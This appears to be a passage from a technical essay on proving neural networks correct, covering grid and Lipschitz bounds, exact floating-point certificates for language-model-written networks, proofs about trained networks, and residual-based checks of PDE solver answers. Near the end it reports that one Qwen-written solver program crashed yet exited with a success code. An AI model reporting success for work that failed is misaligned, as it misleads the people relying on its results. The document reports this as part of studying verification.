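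The last option is to make the deployed network deterministic. Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation can be practically sound if the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding rules as the network. A later software or hardware change that alters any of these would require a new proof. According to *TAO* (2025), libraries that make results reproducible already exist, but they reduce performance and take significant engineering work. *TAO* is a protocol for checking computations that someone else has run. It accepts small differences between machines, within limits that combine proven error bounds with measurements of typical errors.

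## Proofs that a network computes the right value

The battery team's 1.28 °C bound covers only the stability of the estimate. Proving that a network's output is correct also requires a reference value to compare it with, so the proofs below concern tasks with an exact definition, such as computing the sine function, checksums and shortest paths.

### From a grid of checked points to the whole domain

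The first section gave a limit on the error near one checked input, and a grid of checked inputs extends it to the whole domain. Let f be the network and g the function it should compute, with Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g. Suppose the error is at most δ at every grid point, and every input lies within a distance h of one. Between an input and its nearest grid point, the network's output changes by at most L_f h and the target by at most L_g h. So for every input:

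error ≤ δ + (L_f + L_g)h

Suppose a network approximates sin x for x between 0 and π. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.2 and that of sine is 1, so the Lipschitz constant of the error is at most 2.2. The measured error is at most 10⁻⁴ at the grid points, and we want to guarantee at most 10⁻³ everywhere. The error can therefore grow by up to 9 × 10⁻⁴ away from a grid point, so h, the largest distance from any x to the nearest grid point, can be at most 9 × 10⁻⁴ / 2.2, or about 4.09 × 10⁻⁴. Each grid point covers an interval of length 2h, so about 3,840 points cover the range.

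A computer can check that many points almost instantly. But a six-dimensional grid with the same resolution has 3,840⁶ points, or about 3 × 10²¹. At a billion points per second, the check would take about 100,000 years.

The sum L_f + L_g allows for the network rising while the target falls, both at their maximum rates, which never happens with a good approximation. If the team can show that the difference f − g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.2, h can be 11 times larger and 350 points are enough. A six-dimensional grid would then need about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ points, which would take three weeks to check at the same speed.

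The constant L_f applies to the real-arithmetic network, so if the team tests the deployed network at the grid points, it has to add twice the bound on the rounding deviation, as in the battery example. The team also needs reference values with a known error, which are easy to get for sine.

### Checking every input

If the domain is finite, the grid can contain every input. Then h is zero, and the largest error found is the maximum over the whole domain. However, this exhaustive test covers only the order of additions used in that run. In *Spec2Weights* (preprint, November 2026), Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, the result of one run holds for every order.

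The condition applies to one layer at a time. It requires all the layer's inputs to be whole multiples of some power of two, and all its weights to be whole multiples of some power of two. Every product of an input and a weight is then a whole multiple of a common step, and the bias must be too. Nothing in the layer rounds if, for each unit and every input in the domain, the absolute values of the products and the bias add up to at most 2^24 steps.

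Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2^24 exactly, and multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, as long as the result stays within the format's range. Each partial sum is a whole number of steps and can't exceed the total of the absolute values, whatever order the terms are added in, so it is exact. ReLU doesn't round either, and its outputs are multiples of the same step, so the same argument applies to the next layer.

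The condition correctly excludes the earlier example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, because the result is 1 while the absolute values of the terms add up to 2^25 + 1.

Bollig's maximum network meets the condition when both inputs are whole numbers between −5 million and 5 million. The first layer's totals are then at most 10 million and the output's total is at most 15 million, both below 2^24 (about 16.8 million), so the single-precision program matches the formula exactly. The formula is right for all real numbers, so the program always returns the larger input on this domain, even though it fails for 1 and −2^24.

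Where no such formula exists, exhaustive testing can prove the network correct if the condition holds for every layer. The deployed network then equals the real-arithmetic one on the whole domain, and testing each input once covers every order of additions. When there are too many inputs to test, the condition also lets a certifier work in whole numbers.

### Networks that a language model wrote

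Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied this to 15 small networks built without training data or gradient descent. A Claude language model read a plain-language description of each task and wrote a Python program that set every weight. Weights written this way are mostly small whole numbers or short binary fractions, so the totals stay low. The largest total among the networks with a fixed domain was about 1.3 million.

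Twelve of the 15 networks have a certificate of exactness:

| Task | Inputs covered | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 5 operations on all pairs of 8-bit numbers | Every input |
| Day of the week | All dates from 1600 to 2399 | Every input |
| Roman numerals | 1 to 3,999 | Every input, plus a rounding bound |
| Tic-tac-toe (never loses) | All games | Every input |
| Packet routing | All 2³² addresses | Every pattern of the 20 bits that matter |
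| Luhn checksum for card numbers | All 10¹⁶ numbers of 16 digits | Dynamic programming |
| Validity of a Sudoku grid | All filled grids | Check of the weights against a template |
| Hydrogen atoms in a molecule | Neutral molecules of six elements | Check of the weights against a template |
| Check in chess | Boards with one white king and the kings apart | SMT solver |
| Shortest paths | Graphs with edge lengths 1 to 5, for distances up to 4,096 | Induction |
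| Distance in a maze | Grids of every size, up to 1.39 million steps | Induction |
| Gene finder | DNA of every length | Search of all reachable states |

Of the other three, a tax calculator has only an error bound. The last two decode noisy signals and detect motion, tasks that have no exact answer.

As the Luhn row shows, a certificate can cover 10¹⁶ inputs in a tenth of a second. The Luhn rule turns each of the 16 digits into a contribution from 0 to 9, and a number is valid if the contributions add up to a multiple of 10. The total is therefore one of 145 values, from 0 to 144. The certifier goes through the positions one by one and keeps each distinct state of the hidden units only once, which leaves 145 cases to check.

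The gene finder carries information from one group of three DNA letters to the next, so it can run on a string of any length. The certifier tested all 64 possible groups from every state the gene finder could reach. It found only three such states, so checking these 192 transitions covers every string.

A failed certification can also expose an error in the network. In the first version of the day-of-week network, one constant was 4 instead of 5, and the exhaustive check showed that every date was off by one day. Correcting the constant made the network exact.

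Ordinary testing would have caught that error at once, but it misses subtler ones. The researchers changed one weight at a time in four of the networks. Of the 567 changes that broke exactness, tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42. Of those, 29 were in the routing network, where a faulty route may affect only a small part of the address space. The certificates correctly classified every change.

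To test whether the method works beyond the original 15 specifications, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new ones with random tables and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. The first submissions for all 25 checksums, routing tables and calendars were exact, and the five tax schedules came within $0.11 at every whole dollar. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, passed 23 of the 30, and 25 when it could think for longer and run its code. In these counts, a tax network passed if its error was at most $1. The specifications were new examples of familiar kinds of task, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works on unfamiliar kinds.

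### Where these certificates stop

The shortest-path network stores how close each node is to the source rather than how far away it is. The source starts at 4,096 and every other node at 0. In each round, a node compares its own value with each neighbour's value minus the length of the connecting edge, and keeps the largest. At the end, the network subtracts each node's value from 4,096 to get its distance from the source.

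The certifier checked that the network's update computes this maximum for all 17 million possible pairs of values. An induction over the rounds then shows that, on a graph of any size, a network run for enough rounds outputs the true distance up to 4,096 and incorrectly outputs 4,096 for any longer distance.

Before running the network, the researchers predicted that on a path whose edges all have length 5, it would first fail at node 820, because 819 × 5 is 4,095 and 820 × 5 is 4,100. It did. The network had passed every earlier test on graphs of up to 200 nodes. A user can guard against the failure by rejecting any output of 4,096.

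The tax network's weights are not short binary fractions, so rounding adds to its error. Without rounding, it would be within about 2 cents of the 2024 US schedule for every income up to $2 million. With rounding, the proven limit on the error is $1.90 for single filers and $1.84 for joint filers, for any order of additions. In the order PyTorch used, the error was at most 18 cents at every whole-dollar income. Much of the lost precision comes from adding 30 and subtracting it again, which the network does to select the filing status. The Roman numeral network has similar weights, but its output is always within 0.0088 of the right whole number, so rounding the output to the nearest whole number gives the exact answer.

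Every certificate assumes that each multiplication and addition uses at least single precision with ordinary rounding. Several common settings break this assumption:

- TF32, a reduced-precision mode for matrix multiplication
- automatic conversion to 16-bit formats
- compiler options that reorder arithmetic into lower precision
- Winograd or Fourier methods for convolutions, which compute different intermediate values

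In half precision, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart, so the shortest-path network can't represent 4,096 − 5 = 4,091 exactly and is wrong from the first edge. The maze network failed after 684 steps in half precision and after 88 in bfloat16.

A network gives wrong answers without warning on inputs outside its stated domain. For example, the day-of-week network returns a weekday for a date that doesn't exist. Certification also doesn't catch mistakes in the specification, so a network for an outdated tax schedule would pass as easily as one for the current schedule.

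### What training on examples misses

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks with the same architectures by gradient descent, after tuning the settings. The written networks scored 100 per cent on all of these tests:

| Task | Training examples | Test | Trained networks correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luhn checksum | 10.2 million numbers | New numbers | 49.3–51.0 (chance is 50) |
| Day of the week | 1900–2099 | Other centuries | 6.7–15.4 (chance is 14.3) |
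| Roman numerals | 1–999 | 1,000–3,999 | 0 |
| 8-bit addition | 1% of inputs | Remaining inputs | 42.2–54.5 |
| Maze distance | 10 × 10 mazes | 30 × 30 mazes | 0.005–0.15 |
| Packet routing | 3,000 packets | New packets | 98.2–98.5 |
| Sudoku validity | Freshly generated grids | New grids | 100 |

The comparison is uneven because the language model was given the rule, while the trained networks were given only examples. It shows what examples fail to convey, and the preprint proves two reasons for this failure.

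The gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so a weight gets no training if its input is always zero in the training data. The day-of-week network has a separate input for each possible century digit, and dates from 1900 to 2099 never switch some of them on. Adding more dates from those two centuries would not train the weights on those inputs.

Encoding the century as a single number, which is active in training, didn't help, and accuracy fell to between 0.6 and 2.9 per cent. The training examples don't determine the correct outputs outside the range they cover. Suppose two tax schedules agree up to $600,000, and above that one charges 10 percentage points more. At $800,000 they differ by $20,000. A learner trained only on incomes up to $500,000 has no data that distinguishes them, so its expected error at $800,000 is at least $10,000 on one of them.

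The other result explains why checksums are difficult. One in ten random numbers is valid under the Luhn rule, and knowing any 15 of the 16 digits leaves that chance at exactly one in ten, because only one value of the missing digit makes the number valid. An incomplete set of digits therefore doesn't help a network predict validity. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that across a large family of such checksums, the gradient is nearly the same whichever one produced the labels, and that the difference shrinks exponentially as numbers get longer. Training did fail on the Luhn rule, but the theorem doesn't prove that it had to.

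These two results cover only some of the failures. The preprint has no theorem for the maze or the Roman numerals. Its earlier claim that gradient descent cannot learn the Sudoku rule was withdrawn after better training reached 100 per cent.

### Proofs about trained networks

Some trained networks have been proved correct, although the whole-number argument rarely applies to trained weights and a perfect test score on Sudoku grids does not count as a proof.

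In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU networks to recover a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. A signal might consist of 50 numbers, only 5 of them non-zero, and each of 30 measurements is a weighted sum of all 50. The network has to identify the 5 non-zero positions, and solving a system of linear equations then gives their values.

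Checking the network doesn't require solving the problem, because the verifier starts from the signal, computes the measurements, and checks whether the network finds the correct non-zero positions. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose 5 positions out of 50, and infinitely many signals for each choice, so the verifier uses linear relaxation to bound the outputs for many choices at once. If the bound is too loose, the verifier fixes the next non-zero position and recomputes the bound.

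Bunel and colleagues proved every network they trained correct for signals of up to 50 entries whose non-zero entries are between 0.5 and 1. Verification took from seconds to hours and was slower with fewer measurements. For one problem with 30 entries, a solver also found a signal that basis pursuit, a standard method, recovers incorrectly, although basis pursuit doesn't use the fact that the non-zero entries are at least 0.5. The proofs do not cover rounding.

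#### Algorithms on graphs

The essay *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021) stated that neural networks could not guarantee correct results for all inputs, even on a task as simple as sorting. Researchers have since obtained such guarantees for some trained networks by restricting their design.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, force a network to move between a finite number of predefined states, as a conventional algorithm does. Their networks got perfect test scores, and the design makes it possible to prove the learned algorithm correct for any test data. The training data must include the algorithm's individual steps, so the algorithm must already be known.

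The proof in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs only the network's results on a few small graphs. The network updates each node using a minimum over its neighbours, as the Bellman–Ford algorithm does. Bellman–Ford repeatedly sets a node's distance to the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the length of the connecting edge. After K rounds, it has the shortest distances over paths of at most K edges.

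The training loss is the average error plus a penalty η for every non-zero parameter. Suppose the network has L layers, each containing small networks that are m layers deep. Nerem and colleagues show that mL + mK + K non-zero parameters are enough to run the algorithm perfectly, and that no network with fewer can fit the training graphs. The lowest possible loss is therefore η(mL + mK + K).

If a trained network's loss is within ε of this minimum, and η is small enough, its output has a relative error of at most Mε on every graph whose total edge length is below a fixed limit. M is the number of nodes that the source can reach in the training graphs. For example, if M is 100 and the loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum, the error is at most 1 per cent, even on a graph with a million nodes. Since the minimum is known in advance, anyone can calculate this error bound from the training loss.

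But gradient descent cannot directly minimize a count of non-zero parameters, because the count doesn't change smoothly. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead penalized the sum of the parameters' absolute values, a penalty the theorem doesn't cover. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) addresses this gap with a simpler training set and a penalty that gradient descent can minimize.

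#### Small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could run each network on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92 per cent, which leaves about 13,000 wrong answers per network. Because such a network is sometimes wrong, the most anyone can prove about it is how often it is right.

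The exhaustive check took about 2^47 arithmetic operations per network. To shorten the proof, the researchers studied the weights and found that the network gives each number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, then copies the number that gets the most attention. They proved that if the network is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more complex inputs made from the same numbers. Checking only the simple inputs took about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer, and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent.

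Shorter proofs gave much weaker results. One with about 2^21 operations proved only 70.2 per cent. To save work, these proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume the worst case for the resulting errors. Each error may be small, but their worst possible combination can be orders of magnitude larger than the actual total error. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a problem for larger networks too, since there may be no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

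Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended this work to small transformers that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. Part of such a network approximates an integral, with each hidden unit contributing one rectangle under a curve. In the limit of infinitely many units, the score for a candidate answer c is proportional to

cos(k(a + b − c))

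where k is a frequency that the network has learned. The score is highest when c is the right remainder. To bound the error with finitely many units, Yip and colleagues multiply the curve's steepest slope by the distance from the nearest sampled point, much as in the grid argument for sine.

The result bounds the error in one part of the network but doesn't prove that its final answers are right. There are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so trying them all is enough to check whether the network adds correctly. The bound matters more as a test of whether the researchers have understood the mechanism, since that understanding would be necessary when there are too many inputs to try.

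#### Exact addition and multiplication

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves a result about training rather than about a finished network. The method breaks binary addition into local rules, such as how to add two bits and pass on a carry, and trains the network on one example of each rule. The network then applies the rules repeatedly, and its outputs are rounded to 0 or 1 after every step. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 training examples, although there are more than a million possible pairs.

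According to the theorem, a large enough collection of two-layer networks, averaged together, learns to add and multiply exactly with high probability. But the theorem assumes infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't certify any network that a computer can run. For 10-bit addition, one could test a real network on every pair of inputs.

None of the proofs described here covers arithmetic by a large language model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified no transformers, and the ones Gross and colleagues certified had a single layer and a vocabulary of 64 numbers. A large language model cannot be checked on every input, because numbers of up to ten digits form 10²⁰ pairs and a user can phrase the same sum in many ways. A language model can instead write a program for a fixed rule, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede is simpler than writing a network. They see a use for certified networks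 where the system has to run a network anyway, for example on a chip built for that purpose or inside a larger model that combines learned and exact parts.

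## Checking each answer instead of the network

A user can check a single answer even if nobody can prove anything about the network that produced it. An *a posteriori error bound* is an upper limit on the error of one answer, calculated by examining the answer itself. The method needs an equation, or some other condition, that the right answer satisfies. Such a condition is available when a network solves equations, but the battery team doesn't have one because real cells deviate from its formula.

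### Linear systems

Suppose a network proposes x̂ as the solution of a linear system Ax = b. The *residual*, r = b − Ax̂, measures how far x̂ fails to satisfy the equations. Since Ax = b, it follows that A(x − x̂) = r, so

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖

The norm of the inverse matrix makes a large difference. For the system x + y = 2, x − y = 0, it is about 0.71, so a residual of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.00007. Now consider

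x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is (1, 1). The answer (2, 0) satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001, but it is 1.41 away from the solution. The norm of the inverse is about 20,000, so the bound on this distance is about 20,000 × 0.0001 = 2.

This bound holds for any x̂, whether it comes from a network or a random guess. It also covers rounding inside the deployed network, because any rounding error is already part of the answer. Only the checker's arithmetic has to be protected against rounding error, for example by rounding every limit outwards.

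Finding ‖A⁻¹‖ can take more computation than the rest of the check. If a checker computes an approximate inverse R with ‖I − RA‖ ≤ q < 1, then ‖A⁻¹‖ ≤ ‖R‖/(1 − q). For a full 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, computing the residual takes about a million multiplications, solving the system by elimination about 330 million, and computing an inverse about a billion. If the same matrix comes up repeatedly, the checker needs to compute R only once. But multiplying R by each new b then gives an approximate solution with about as much computation as the check, so the network is unnecessary.

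The check takes little computation when the structure of the matrix gives a bound on ‖A⁻¹‖. If every diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row by at least m > 0, then ‖A⁻¹‖ is at most 1/m, provided both norms measure a vector by its largest entry in absolute value.

### Differential equations

For a differential equation, the answer is a function. Suppose a network returns v(t) as a solution of u' = −u. Its residual is v' + v, which would be zero for an exact solution. If the residual is r(t), the error e = v − u satisfies e' = −e + r. Old errors therefore decay while the residual adds new ones. If |r| never exceeds δ and the initial error is e₀ in absolute value, then

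error at time t ≤ e₀e⁻ᵗ + δ(1 − e⁻ᵗ)

The error from the residual never exceeds δ, however long the calculation runs. For u' = u, errors grow instead:

error at time t ≤ e₀eᵗ + δ(eᵗ − 1)

With no initial error and δ = 10⁻⁴, the first bound stays below 0.0001, but the second reaches about 2.2 at t = 10. A network can have an error this large, because v = u + δ(eᵗ − 1) has a residual of exactly δ. An error of 2.2 is about 0.01 per cent of the true solution if u starts at 1, since u is then about 22,026 at t = 10. If u starts at 0, the true solution stays at 0 and the same error makes the answer useless.

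A small residual certifies accuracy only if the equation is stable, meaning that its nearby solutions don't move apart quickly. For a general equation u' = f(u), suppose the gap between any two solutions grows at a rate of at most λ. The error bound then multiplies δ by (e^(λt) − 1)/λ. For a chaotic system, λ is positive, so this bound soon becomes too large to use.

### Residuals between the sample points

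A *physics-informed neural network* (PINN) takes coordinates such as time and position and returns the approximate value of a differential equation's solution at that point. Training reduces the equation's residual at sampled points. Each network normally represents one solution, so a bound over its whole domain still checks only one answer.

*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of how sampling can miss a large residual. The network solves the diffusion-sorption equation, which models contaminants spreading through groundwater. It takes 2.7 milliseconds per evaluation, while a classical solver takes about a minute. The largest residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points, but 21.09 among a million.

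Derivatives make such spikes easy to hide. The ripple 0.001 sin(10,000x) changes a solution by at most 0.001, but changes its slope by up to 10 and its second derivative by up to 100,000.

Eiras and colleagues take the value of 21.09 as a sign that the network failed to learn the solution. That is plausible, but one large residual doesn't prove it. For u' = −u, a residual of 21 that lasts for a millionth of a time unit adds at most 0.000021 to the error.

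To turn the residual into a certificate, a program divides the domain into boxes and encloses the network's values and derivatives on each one. For example, the one-unit network v(t) = tanh(t) solves u' = 1 − u² exactly, so its residual v' + v² − 1 is zero. For t between 0 and 0.5, v² lies between 0 and 0.214 and v' between 0.786 and 1. Interval arithmetic does not account for the relation between v² and v', so it only bounds the residual between −0.214 and 0.214. Dividing the interval into 364 equal pieces brings the bound on the residual's size below 0.001. In two dimensions, dividing each side into 364 pieces would produce about 132,000 boxes.

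Eiras and colleagues' method, ∂-CROWN, extends the linear bounds of CROWN to first and second derivatives. It first finds bounds on the input to every hidden unit, then reuses them as it bounds the derivatives layer by layer. The work grows in proportion to the number of layers, whereas full back-substitution would grow with its square. They applied the method to four equations, including Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow:

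∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) ∂²u/∂x² = 0

Eiras and colleagues call a solution "globally correct" if its initial error, boundary error and largest residual are all within set tolerances. This does not meet the definition of correctness used here, because it does not limit the distance from the true solution. They acknowledge that they cannot bound that distance for general equations, and they examine its relation to the residual only by experiment.

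The largest residual is also a poor guide when the spikes are narrow. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, bound integrals instead, such as the integral of the squared residual. Their algorithm, AdaQuad, works as follows:

1. Divide the domain into boxes and find a lower and an upper limit for the integrand on each.
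2. Multiply these limits by the volume of the box and add them up, which gives a lower and an upper limit on the integral.
3. Choose the boxes with the largest gaps between their limits, until they account for a fraction θ of the total gap.
4. Split those boxes and repeat.

If splitting leaves at most a fraction ρ of the gap in the chosen boxes, each round multiplies the total gap by at most 1 − θ(1 − ρ). When θ and ρ are both one half, this factor is 0.75, and 24 rounds reduce the gap to about a thousandth of its original size. The theorem limits the number of rounds but not the number of boxes, which can grow quickly. For residuals, Gründler and colleagues halved each chosen box along every axis. Their theorem does not guarantee that this rule achieves the required reduction, but the gap shrank at the predicted rate in their tests.

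One test used a PINN with three hidden layers of 32 units to solve an equation on the unit square whose exact solution is tanh(x + y − 1). AdaQuad bounded the network's residual inside the square. Converting that into a bound on the solution error requires a stability constant, which plays the same role as ‖A⁻¹‖ and equals 1/(2π²) for this equation. If the network matched the boundary values exactly, its root-mean-square error would therefore be at most about a twentieth of its root-mean-square residual. Any error on the boundary must be bounded separately.

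### Melting fronts and obstacles

Damircheli (2026), in *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems*, bounds the solution error itself. An obstacle problem describes something that changes over time but cannot pass a barrier, such as a membrane pressed against a rigid surface. Some melting problems have the same form. In the version Damircheli tested, the solution u satisfies

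∂u/∂t − Δu ≥ f and u ≥ g

where Δ adds up the second derivatives in space, f is a known source and g is the obstacle. At every point, at least one of the two conditions holds with equality. Away from the obstacle u follows the ordinary heat equation, and in contact with it u equals g.

Three network outputs represent the solution (v), the flux (τ, which should equal −∇u) and the contact force (μ). The program first replaces v by the larger of v and g, so that the answer never passes the obstacle. With v̂ for this corrected answer, Damircheli proves that

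(flux error)² ≤ S + I + 2C + kR

- S is the integral of the squared difference between τ and −∇v̂.
- I is the integral of the squared error at the start.
- C is the integral of μ(v̂ − g), which is positive if the networks give a contact force where there is no contact.
- R is the integral of the squared residual f − ∂v̂/∂t − div τ + μ.

The constant k is 1/π² for an interval of length 1 and 1/(2π²) for the unit square. The right-hand side depends only on the problem's data and the networks' outputs, so a program can bound it without using the solution. Damircheli's program does this with outward rounding on up to 8 million cells. A related inequality bounds the error in the gradient.

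The table gives the results for three networks per problem. Percentages are relative to the size of the true flux, except in the first column of the last row.

| Problem | Certified limit on flux error (%) | Actual flux error (%) | Limit divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting front, one dimension | 25.6–26.3 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Expanding disk, two dimensions | 28.2–33.9 | 8 | 3.7–4.1 |
| Expanding ellipse, two dimensions | 59.9–65.4 | 21–23 | 2.7–3.2 |
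| Rising obstacle, one dimension | 662–701 | 125 | 1.3 |

The actual errors come from ordinary numerical calculations and are not certified. No formula gives the exact solution for the rising obstacle, so the program divides by a guaranteed lower bound on the size of the flux. That bound is only about a quarter of the true size, which inflates the percentage.

On the disk, the certified limit is well above the actual error. On the rising obstacle, the limit is close to the actual error, and the networks are bad. Their contact force fell almost to zero during training, so the uncorrected solution went through the obstacle nearly as if it weren't there. The certificate alone could not have shown this, since a high limit is compatible with a small error. Damircheli needed a conventional solution to tell the two cases apart.

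None of these bounds covers the position of the moving front, which may be exactly what someone modelling a melting process wants to know.

### A checker that never sees the network

The methods for PINNs need the network's weights. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) describes a checker that uses only the problem and the answer. The problem comes from a heart treatment in which a catheter delivers electric pulses to tissue. The electric potential u satisfies ∇·(σ∇u) = 0, where σ is the conductivity, and one quantity of interest is the impedance between the electrode and the ground.

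The solver supplies a potential field with the right voltages on the electrode and the ground, and a current field that conserves charge exactly. Neither has to be the true field. A small circuit shows why two wrong guesses can still give a correct bound. It has a 1 Ω resistor in series with a pair of 2 Ω resistors in parallel, so its true resistance is 2 Ω.

With 1 V across the circuit, a guess of 0.4 V across the first resistor and 0.6 V across the pair gives a power of 0.16 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.52 W. The true voltages minimize the power, so the resistance is at least 1/0.52, or about 1.92 Ω. With 1 A through the circuit, a guess that the pair splits the current into 0.6 A and 0.4 A gives a power of 1 + 0.72 + 0.32 = 2.04 W. The true currents minimize this power too, so the resistance is at most 2.04 Ω. These bounds don't require solving the circuit or finding a stability constant.

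Dovelos's checker does the same with fields. It tests the boundary values and the conservation of charge exactly, then bounds the energies with 256-bit interval arithmetic. When FEniCSx, a widely used simulation package, supplied both fields, the checker proved that the impedance lies between 93.950274 and 93.950276 Ω.

Engineers usually check a simulation by refining the grid and seeing whether the answers settle down. Dovelos put five one-line bugs into a correct solver, and the answers settled down every time. The checker caught all five:

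| Bug | Reported impedance (Ω) | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | Rejected, wrong boundary values |
| Only the bottom face of the electrode at the set voltage | 390.9 | Rejected, wrong boundary values |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 | Refuted, interval 88.62–93.98 |
| Geometric weight missing | 0.393 | Refuted, interval 40.34–93.98 |
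| Factor of 2π missing in the current | 590.0 | Refuted, interval 93.90–93.98 |

The lower end of each interval comes from the energy of the solver's potential. Swapping the conductivities or leaving out the geometric weight makes that potential wrong, which reduces the lower end to 88.62 or 40.34 Ω. Leaving out the factor of 2π makes only the reported impedance wrong, so the interval stays narrow in that case. The first bug in the table changes the impedance by only 0.2 per cent, so a rough plausibility test would miss it.

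Dovelos also checked networks that replace the solver. The most successful ones predict a few coefficients, which combine patterns from earlier solutions into both fields. On 18 test problems inside the training range, the certified intervals were at most 0.0021 per cent wide. On 14 problems outside it, they were 0.27 to 25 per cent wide, and all contained the true value. Statistical 90 per cent intervals, calibrated on problems like those in training, missed the true value in all 14 cases.

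*Fourier neural operators*, which predict the value at every grid point separately, did much worse. On one test, half of the errors were below 0.36 millivolts in a field of 1 volt, yet the certified intervals were at least a thousand times wider than the impedance. Some grid cells are only a nanometre thick, and an error of 0.1 millivolts across such a cell creates a false electric field of 100,000 volts per metre, whose energy dominates the bound. The answers are at fault as well as the check, because the impedance calculated from the predicted potential was 98 to 99 per cent too low.

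A certificate of this kind covers numerical error in the stated problem, but not whether the equation and the conductivities describe a real heart. The method also relies on the problem being linear, steady and of a type that minimizes energy, though Dovelos expects it to extend to some non-linear conductivities.

### When a check fails

If a check fails because the bound is loose, a finer partition helps. On the expanding disk, going from 3.5 to 8 million cells lowered one network's certified flux error from 39.5 to 28.2 per cent. If the check fails because the answer is bad, adding cells barely helps. On the rising obstacle, four times as many cells lowered the bound by about half a per cent. A system can therefore refine once or twice and stop when the bound no longer falls. AdaQuad also gives a lower limit on the residual, and if that limit is above the tolerance, refinement cannot make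 the check pass.

The system then has to improve the answer or replace it. For linear equations, it can solve Ad = r approximately and add d to the answer. It can also use the network's answer as the starting point for an iterative solver, or discard that answer and run a classical solver. Falling back on a classical solver is safe however badly the network performs, as long as the system checks the solver's answer too.

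Dovelos's results suggest that, with a tolerance of 0.1 per cent, the system would accept all 18 answers inside the training range and send all 14 outside it to the solver. It would not need a separate test for unfamiliar inputs.

The network takes about a millisecond and the check about 1.1 seconds, while FEniCSx takes 3.8 seconds to compute both fields, so a certified classical answer takes 4.9 seconds. If a fraction p of the network's answers fail the check, the average time with the network is about 1.1 + 4.9p seconds. This is 1.6 seconds if 10 per cent fail, and the network saves time if fewer than about 78 per cent fail. The network alone would be thousands of times faster than the solver, but the check reduces the gain to at most about fourfold. A system with a strict deadline gains nothing, because it has to allow 6 seconds for the case where the network fails.

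If a network supplies only the potential, checking it with Dovelos's method takes about as long as solving for the potential, because the method has to compute a suitable current. Computing the current gives a nearly exact upper limit on the impedance even when the supplied potential is zero everywhere except at the boundary, so the network contributes little to the result.

Checking takes far longer for the obstacle problems. On the rising obstacle, training a network took about 4 minutes and certifying it took about 14, while a conventional solver took about 2 seconds. Each disk network took more than 4.5 hours to certify. Damircheli claims no advantage over a conventional solver. Given these times, a certificate makes sense only if someone already has to use the network for another reason.

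### Answers from language models

A language model can hand a calculation to a program or write a proof for a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq. Either way, the guarantee covers that one answer and not the model, so it gives no assurance about the model's next answer. The model can also set up the wrong calculation. If a user asks for the price of an £80 coat after a 15 per cent discount and the model sends 80 × 0.15 to a calculator, the calculator correctly returns the discount, £12, but the coat costs £68. Likewise, a person still has to check that a formal statement matches the question, as with Murray's Rocq proofs.

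Dovelos tried this with three solvers that language models wrote for the heart problem. The program from Claude Opus 5.5 was correct, and the checker certified its impedance to within 0.1 per cent. One program from Qwen 3.8 never solved the equation. It left every interior point at 0 volts and reported about 0.00006 Ω, yet its answers converged as the grid became finer. The checker could prove only that the true impedance was between 0.00006 and 93.98 Ω, which did not support the program's answer. Another Qwen program crashed but exited with the code for success.

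## Mathematical limits on accurate and stable networks

A team may fail to produce a certified network that is both accurate and stable because no such network exists, because one exists but no algorithm can find it, or because the team has one but its verifier is too weak to certify it. Mathematicians have proved theorems about each possibility, and a theorem about one often leaves the others open.

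### Which networks exist

By the *universal approximation theorem*, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer is within ε of the function everywhere in the set. The general version allows any number of inputs and almost any activation function that is not a polynomial.

*Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function and Formal Proof of the Universal Approximation Theorem* (Bryant, Woodcock and Foster, 2025) proves the one-input version of the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. The proof builds the network from steep sigmoids, S-shaped units that rise from 0 to 1 almost like steps. The steps are evenly spaced, and the height of each is the change in the function since the previous one. The proof's formula requires about 31,400 units to approximate sin x between 0 and π with an error below 0.001. A ReLU network can reach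 the same accuracy with far fewer units, since 36 straight pieces are enough.

A network that accurately approximates a stable function is nearly as stable as the function itself, by the bound in the first section. Accuracy and stability therefore don't conflict in principle, at least in real arithmetic.

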